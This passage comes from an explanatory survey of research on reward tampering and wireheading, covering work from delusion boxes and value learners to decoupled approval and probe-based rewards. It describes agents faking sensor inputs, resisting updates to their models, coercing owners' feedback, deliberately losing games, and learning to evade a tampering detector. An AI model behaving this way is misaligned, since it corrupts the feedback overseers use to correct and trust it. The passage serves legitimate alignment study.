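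Hibbard works out his second example numerically. Every fourth step, a coin toss sets a hidden switch $s$ to on or off, and the switch stays there until the next toss. The agent normally observes the switch, but it can instead choose the value it observes, which is a simple delusion box. It earns 1 whenever the guess in its previous action matches the switch's current position.

During an initial learning period, the agent can discover that the switch is distinct from the agent's observation of it. If the agent fakes the observation for a step or two and then stops, the observation returns to its old value, so something outside the observation must have stored that value. The agent's utility then depends on the switch itself rather than on the observation.

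An honest agent guesses correctly on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average of $(3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875$. An agent that stays in the box never sees the result of a toss, so it averages 0.5. This difference shows only that the agent will not stay in the box permanently. The agent needs to look only once after each toss, so it could fake the other three observations without lowering its average.

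Hibbard proved a stronger result for his first example, where the agent never uses the box. Three hidden variables follow a fixed cycle, with a 1% chance of a deviation at each step, and the agent earns utility by guessing the one variable it cannot observe. Since a deviation can happen at any time, observing the other variables is always useful.

Hibbard acknowledged that two examples are not a general proof. Both examples also reward the agent for guessing something that its actions cannot change, so they make accurate observation valuable by design. In a fully deterministic world, an agent that had learned an accurate model would gain nothing from further observation, and would then have no reason either to avoid the box or to use it.

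A more practical difficulty is that the designer has to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard gives the example of a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent has to find what corresponds to John Smith and to his health in its learned model. The description may match nothing, or several things. Hibbard assumed that algorithms for this matching would exist and expected designers to know enough about the physical world to write workable descriptions.

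The model also has to be accurate. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepted this but thought that agents with bad models would fail in simpler ways before wireheading became a problem, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

### Reward-input tampering

Everitt and colleagues modeled the delusion box again using causal influence diagrams, and called the problem reward-input tampering. A designer writes a reward function assuming that its inputs are related in a certain way to the facts that matter for the task. Some variation in this relation is acceptable, since a robot has to be able to turn its head. The agent tampers when it pushes the relation outside the range the designer intended.

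A modified version of the grid of rocks and diamonds shows how an agent can fool its own sensors. The agent now sees only four tiles, and its reward depends on the diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Stepping on a particular tile adds a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The fakes stay in view wherever the agent goes, but trying to add a fifth removes them all. The agent gets the most reward by covering its view with four fakes and walking to the goal area, since the grid has only one real diamond to deliver.

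In the diagram, a path runs from the agent's action through the state of the camera to the observation and then to the reward. A standard reinforcement-learning agent may therefore have an instrumental goal to tamper with the inputs (Claim 6). The agent also needs good observations to plan, which gives it some reason to keep the camera clear. If the reward function uses a separate camera, the agent has no such reason to leave that camera alone, because tampering with it doesn't degrade the agent's own observations.

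Claim 7 is a formal version of Dewey's answer. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, a history-based reward function, which takes in all past actions and observations, can avoid the problem. It could give reward only while the agent follows that policy. In the grid, it would reward an agent that steps up once, walks right and stops. But a designer who knew the policy could program it directly. A useful reward function would recognise a finished task however the agent completed it, and Claim 7 does not show how to build one.

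### Rewards computed from beliefs

Everitt and colleagues' other solution, a belief-based reward function, develops Hibbard's idea. An agent that plans with a predictive model usually keeps a belief state, which summarizes what its history implies about the world. The reward function takes this belief state as its input. A history-based function could do anything that a belief-based one can, because the belief state contains no information that isn't in the history. But the belief state is shorter, and it contains everything that the agent uses to plan.

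Belief-based rewards create a new target for tampering, the predictive model that produces the beliefs. Suppose one predictive model encodes "90% sure that the diamond is in the goal area" as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model encodes the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function designed for the first format would reward the agent for keeping the diamond out of the goal area. A TI-considering agent, which foresees such changes, may therefore have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model (Claim 8). It could resist an update that would improve its predictions, unless the reward function received a matching update. A TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the model (Claim 9). Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model is private, as the reward function is in Claim 3.

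Under Claim 9, the reward function must still interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. If it misinterprets some belief states, the agent may gain reward by entering them. The beliefs must also cover the right facts. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to track the real diamond only if some future observation might reveal the diamond. This condition holds in the grid because the agent can clear the fake pictures from its view. If the pictures permanently covered the whole view, a model could predict every later image without representing what was behind them.

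Demski divided the delusion box problem into an easy version and a hard one, as with wireheading. In the easy version, the agent's model represents the box correctly, so a utility function defined on the model assigns no value to what the box displays. The hard version arises because no agent has a perfect model. Demski asked how to guarantee that an agent avoids "generalized delusion boxes", which its model does not represent as delusions. For example, if the robot's model classifies any shiny floor as clean, the robot may wax over the dirt and judge the floor clean.

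Some recent work on language models computes rewards from internal representations. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct its own false statements. They had a stronger model grade sample retractions and corrections, then trained probes, small networks that read a model's internal activations, to predict those grades. During reinforcement learning, the model chose whether to maintain, retract or correct a doubtful claim, and the probes scored the result at about a ninetieth of the grader's cost.

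The full system was 58% less likely to produce false claims than the original model. It used other probes to flag doubtful claims and chose the best of 32 attempted fixes for each. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place.

Africa and Ting's models could raise their reward by writing down a higher grade. A probe prevents this because it does not depend on what the model reports about itself. Prasad and colleagues also ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model during training, so training could not change the internal representations that the probes had learned to read. This avoids the format problem behind Claim 8, but the reward no longer comes from the trained agent's own beliefs.

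How well such probes work depends on what the activations encode. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier attempts to predict rewards from internal representations had not identified how the hidden states organise reward information. Prasad and colleagues argue that simple probes leave less room for reward hacking than a large reward model, which can fit the same limited data in many ways. But if the frozen model mistakes a false correction for a true one, the probes may reward the false correction, and the model in training can then learn to produce more of them.

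## Can an agent learn what people want without steering what it learns?

Hibbard's model-based agent still needs a designer to write down its goal. Dewey's value learner is meant for Demski's hard problem, where nobody can do that. It starts with a pool of possible utility functions and treats its history as evidence about which one is right. Dewey's equation (3) is

$$y_k = \arg\max_{y_k} \sum_{x_k\,yx_{k+1:m}} P_1(yx_{\le m} \mid yx_{<k}\,y_k) \sum_{U} U(yx_{\le m})\, P_2(U \mid yx_{\le m})$$

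Here $P_1$ predicts the complete history, as $P$ did in equation (2), and $P_2$ is the probability that $U$ is the right utility function given that history. The agent scores each possible future by averaging the utilities that the functions in the pool assign to it, with weights that depend on the evidence that future would contain.

Suppose the kitchen robot has to bring its owner a drink. It has two candidate utility functions, "coffee" and "tea", each with a probability of 50%. Bringing coffee is worth 1 if "coffee" is correct, bringing tea is worth 0.6 if "tea" is correct, and the wrong drink is worth nothing. If the robot brings coffee without asking, its expected utility is 0.5. If it asks and the owner answers honestly, its expected utility is $(1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8$.

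Asking the owner helps only because the robot scores the drink with the weights it will have after hearing the answer. Its current weights value coffee at 0.5 and tea at 0.3 whatever the owner says. *Value learners & wireheading*, a post about Dewey's paper, makes the same point with a drone that does not know whether to deliver a sandwich to its customer's home or office. The drone will use resources to find out only if it judges the delivery by what it will have learned.

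Now suppose the robot can threaten the owner into saying "coffee". If $P_2$ counts the coerced answer as evidence, "coffee" becomes certain and bringing coffee is worth 1, so the threat scores higher than the honest question.

Dewey argued in a footnote that an agent with coherent probabilities cannot purposefully make any utility function likelier. The condition that blocks the threat is that the weights the agent expects to have later must average out to its present weights, whatever it does:

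$$\sum_{h} P_1(h \mid a)\, P_2(U \mid h) = P(U) \quad \text{for every action } a$$

The threat breaks this condition. The robot is certain to hear "coffee" and would then be certain that the owner wants coffee, so the left side is 1 while $P(\text{coffee})$ is 0.5. A coherent robot that knows the threat will produce "coffee" either way learns nothing from hearing it, and expects only 0.5 from bringing coffee. A coherent robot might instead believe, wrongly, that threatened people tell the truth, but it would then expect to hear "tea" half the time, so the threat would be worth 0.8, no more than asking politely.

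Equation (3) does not enforce this condition, because it takes $P_1$ and $P_2$ as separate inputs. The designer has to make them agree.

*Value learners & wireheading* offers a quick test for designs that may not meet the condition. The test is whether an agent with a magic button that rewrites human brains would raise its expected utility by pressing it. If it would, the design has a problem, even if the agent's only job is to identify handwritten nines. The post suggests having the agent predict changes to its values with a model that leaves out the agent's own influence on them, even if that makes the model inaccurate.

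### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows that Dewey's condition is not enough. It defines a learning process as a rule that gives the probability of each reward function after each complete history. The process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the average reward function it expects to learn. An unriggable process therefore meets a version of Dewey's condition.

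A stronger property is being uninfluenceable. Here the right reward function $R$ depends only on which environment $\mu$ the agent is in, and the history $h$ only helps the agent work out which one that is:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

Their example is a child who chooses a career by asking one parent and adopting the answer. Banking is worth 10 to a child who wants to be a banker, and medicine is worth 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor. If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact about the world, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can determine the career by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable. If each parent independently has an even chance of giving either answer, the choice of parent doesn't change the odds, so the process is unriggable.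 The child can still influence it, because the choice of parent changes the answer whenever the parents disagree.

A chess example shows why this gap matters. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins. With or without this change, it has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its goal.

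Riggable learning can also lead an agent to sacrifice reward under every reward function it is considering. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother loses one point under both reward functions. The child still asks the mother, because that yields a total of 9 and asking the father yields 1. Yet asking the father would score one point higher under either reward function taken on its own. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an optimal agent with an unriggable learning process never makes such a sacrifice, while every riggable process leads to one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

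They also trained agents on a small grid with a father, a mother, some money and a stethoscope. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1, and the researchers treated the mother's answer as correct. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the ordinary learner took the money without asking either of them. Not asking left half the weight in its learned reward on banking, so it valued this plan at 4.9, but it earned −0.1 under the correct reward function. When the parents answered independently, it asked the father because he was nearer. It expected 5.2 but earned 2.45 on average, compared with 5.0 for an agent with an uninfluenceable learning process.

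### Direct learning and counterfactual rewards

In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues describe two uninfluenceable designs. One is the direct learning agent, which tries to maximise the intended reward function and uses feedback only as evidence about it. In the causal influence diagram, no arrow runs from the agent's actions to the intended function, so the agent cannot tamper with it.

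The agent can still affect the feedback, but by Claim 4 its only possible instrumental goal in doing so is to make the feedback more informative about the intended reward function. The claim needs the three assumptions of Claim 2, applied to the feedback instead of the reward function. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, a direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user as soon as possible, which a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to do.

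The designer has to specify how feedback relates to values, for example how likely an owner who wants tea is to say "coffee" under threat. The agent cannot learn this from data because it never observes the intended reward function. The common assumption that people usually choose actions that serve their goals, with some random error, does not describe feedback that the agent has corrupted. If the specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

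The other design uses a counterfactual reward function, the one that people would have given the agent if it had followed a fixed safe policy. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in the envelope in an hour can write the reward itself. The agent could instead be told to maximise the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched it on. It can still put a message in the envelope, but this doesn't change what the person would have written.

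Under the three assumptions of Claim 2, the agent's only possible instrumental goal for its implemented reward function is to make that function more informative about the counterfactual one (Claim 5). The designer no longer has to specify how feedback relates to values. If people's feedback has the same stable causes in the actual and counterfactual worlds, the agent can learn those causes and predict the feedback people would have given in the counterfactual world.

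But the designer has to choose the safe policy, and the agent may ignore any correction that people would not have made if the agent had followed that policy. Suppose the safe policy is to stand still. The robot mops the kitchen and soaks a rug, and the owner tells it to keep water away from rugs. The owner would not have said this if the robot had stood still, so the robot may ignore it.

Neither design removes the motive to get information by unpleasant means. Suppose the robot's owner answers a polite question truthfully only 80% of the time but always tells the truth when threatened. The polite question is now worth $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ and the threat 0.8. This threat meets Dewey's condition because it does not favour either answer. Everitt and colleagues give forceful interrogation as an example of behaviour their claims do not rule out.

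Everitt and colleagues suggest combining uninfluenceable learning with TI-ignoring planning. The agent would plan for what it might learn but ignore possible changes to the learning process. If the process caused trouble, the agent wouldn't resist the user replacing it. This is useful because the designers of an uninfluenceable process have to get a great deal right in advance. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

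### Learning from corrupted feedback

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, tried to keep the agent from corrupting its evidence without making the designer list the ways it might do so. Their agent uses rewards to learn a utility function. For each state $s$ it makes two predictions. $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that its sensor will show reward $r$, and $C(r \mid s)$ is the probability that its candidate utility functions assign to $r$. The agent may take an action only if the two predictions match in every state that might follow. Threatening the robot's owner would fail this check, because the probability of "coffee" is 1 under $B$ and 0.5 under $C$.

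Theorem 14 shows that a permitted action $a$ is worth the average utility of the states it may lead to, with each candidate $u$ weighted by its present probability $C(u)$:

$$V(a) = \sum_{u} C(u) \sum_{s} u(s)\, B(s \mid a)$$

The agent gains nothing by faking the observed reward, because that reward no longer affects how it values actions. Without the restriction, the agent would value every action exactly as a reward maximiser does.

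In the chess example, the agent thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that it is worth 1. A neutral result is worth 0 either way. An unrestricted agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to show 1. That reading fits only the hypothesis that losing is worth 1, so the agent values the plan at 1. The restricted agent values losing at $-2/3 + 1/3 = -1/3$, so it prefers the neutral result.

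The theorem covers a single action followed by a single reward. It also requires the two predictions to match whenever the sensor is working, and Everitt and Hutter left open how to guarantee this in general.

Feedback may also be corrupt for reasons the agent does not know about. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) modelled this with a true reward for each state and a corruption function that turns it into the observed reward. They measured regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than it would under the best policy for its environment.

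If the reward signal can be corrupted in any way, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest possible regret. For every environment, there is another in which good and bad states are reversed, and a different corruption makes the two look identical to the agent. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other.

Their next theorem is more troubling for value learners because it shows that they can fail even on an easier problem. In this problem, at most a few states are corrupt, most states have a decent reward, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. An agent that treats rewards purely as evidence can still do almost as badly as possible. After exploring, it settles in the state that looks best on the evidence, and if that state is corrupt, the agent has no independent way to find out.

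The remedy is decoupled feedback, which lets an agent learn about one state while it is in another. For example, a shower might short-circuit a robot's sensor so that it shows the maximum reward. From the kitchen, the robot could ask a person whether standing in the shower is any good. If at most $q$ states corrupt the feedback, the agent can learn every state's true reward provided it can check each one from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states. In the second case, most of the reports must be right, because at most $q$ of them can be corrupt.

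Where cross-checking is impossible, the 2017 paper proposes a quantilising agent, which picks at random among states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, its average regret is at most about 0.06 under the same favourable assumptions. The test grid had four good tiles, each worth 0.9, and a corrupt tile that showed 1 but was worth 0. A Q-learning agent observed an average reward of 0.924 but earned a true average of 0.009. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 observed 0.915 and earned 0.765. With only one good tile, it earned 0.049, so the method depends on good options greatly outnumbering corrupt ones.

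### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned decoupling into a training method for neural networks. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor how good the other would be. Training updates the policy using only that answer. The answer already takes long-term consequences into account, so the agent optimises one step at a time.

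Suppose a robot can either clean or press a button that adds 10 to the next score it receives. The supervisor gives cleaning 1 and pressing the button 0. If the robot gets feedback on the action it takes, cleaning earns 1 and pressing the button earns 10. With decoupled approval, it gets feedback on a query, which is an action chosen independently of the one it takes. If the robot presses the button, a query about cleaning scores 11 and a query about the button scores 10. If it cleans, the scores are 1 and 0. Cleaning scores 1 more in both cases, so on average training favours cleaning.

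The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every query's score. If the button instead raised only the score for pressing it, training could still reinforce that action. Uesato and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for many real settings.

They tested the method in *REALab*, a simulated 3D world described by Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020). Most simulators send the agent its reward through a channel it cannot affect, but REALab stores feedback as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push or throw. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, and moving the other corrupts all later ones.

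The task was to collect small apples worth 1 each, then unlock a door and take a large apple worth 10. An episode counted as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
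| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Trained on rewards it could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the reduction in tampering came before decoupling. Ordinary approval agents tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but they did not seek the blocks out. Decoupling then lowered the policy-gradient agent's tampering rate to 6%, the same as that of the agent that had nothing to gain from tampering.

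The detector caught every tampering episode by an agent that was not trained against it. But the agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The approval in these experiments came from a network that had already learned the task from secure rewards. The results therefore show what happens when the supervisor judges actions accurately, but not how a person could do so. Decoupling makes accurate judgment harder, since the person has to judge actions that the agent never takes.

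### Successors

*MONA* (2025) keeps one-step optimisation and far-sighted approval. Its agent maximises its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent has no reason to learn an opaque plan that pays off many steps later, because the early steps earn nothing extra unless the overseer sees their value. The overseer evaluates the action the agent takes, so *MONA* lacks the protection of a separate query. The method is meant to replace multi-step reward hacking with single-step hacking, which should be easier to deal with. If overseers wait to see how an action turns out before approving it, they may bring back the longer-term incentive.

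Uesato and colleagues left open whether an agent that never learned to tamper in training might do so later. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that it might, because an AI could come to think of its past rewards as the output of a particular mechanism and seize that mechanism when it first gets the chance. Decoupled approval controls which behaviour training reinforces, but several goals may be consistent with that behaviour, and decoupled approval does not determine which one the agent acquires.

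Agents can also steer what people teach them without a motive to do so. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and a reward model learns from their choices. Suppose a model's better answers also tend to promote a certain brand. People choose the better answers, the reward model learns to favour the brand, and training makes the promotion more common. This can happen even if the model has no information that it is in training. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the process is influenceable because the model's answers determine what people compare. Claims 4 and 5 offer little help because they rule out motives, which this feedback loop does not need.

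*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) is closer to the belief-based rewards of 2021. It tries to train small networks to care for a recipient, including in cases where the network can falsify a report or hide an observation. The training measure depends on the recipient's actual state, which removes the incentive to do either. A theorem gives the share of report-based feedback that the method can tolerate. A large language model would first have to infer the recipient's state from what people write, and it is an open question whether the model forms a suitable internal description.

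### A copy inside the definition

Demski described how an agent could influence people without interacting with them directly. If designers define the agent's values as whatever an idealised society would conclude after long reflection, the agent cannot threaten the society's members, because they are hypothetical. But the society that the agent predicts includes a copy of the agent that advises people.

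The copy runs the same program, so the agent can treat its own decision as determining what the copy does. If it decides to talk people into wanting something easy, the copy does the same in the idealised society. This changes the society's conclusions, which in turn change the agent's values. An agent that considered only the physical effects of its actions would miss this opportunity, because those actions can't physically affect a hypothetical world.

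The apparent remedy is for the agent to treat the society's conclusions as fixed when it chooses, even if it knows that they depend on how it chooses. It would then gain nothing by corrupting them, and the designer would not need to foresee every way it could do so. *Value learners & wireheading* calls this reasoning "a sort of weird doublethink", but adds that people reason about morality in a somewhat similar way. The drawback, as with TI-ignoring planning, is that an agent that disregards its influence on the society also has no reason to keep its copy from accidentally misleading people.
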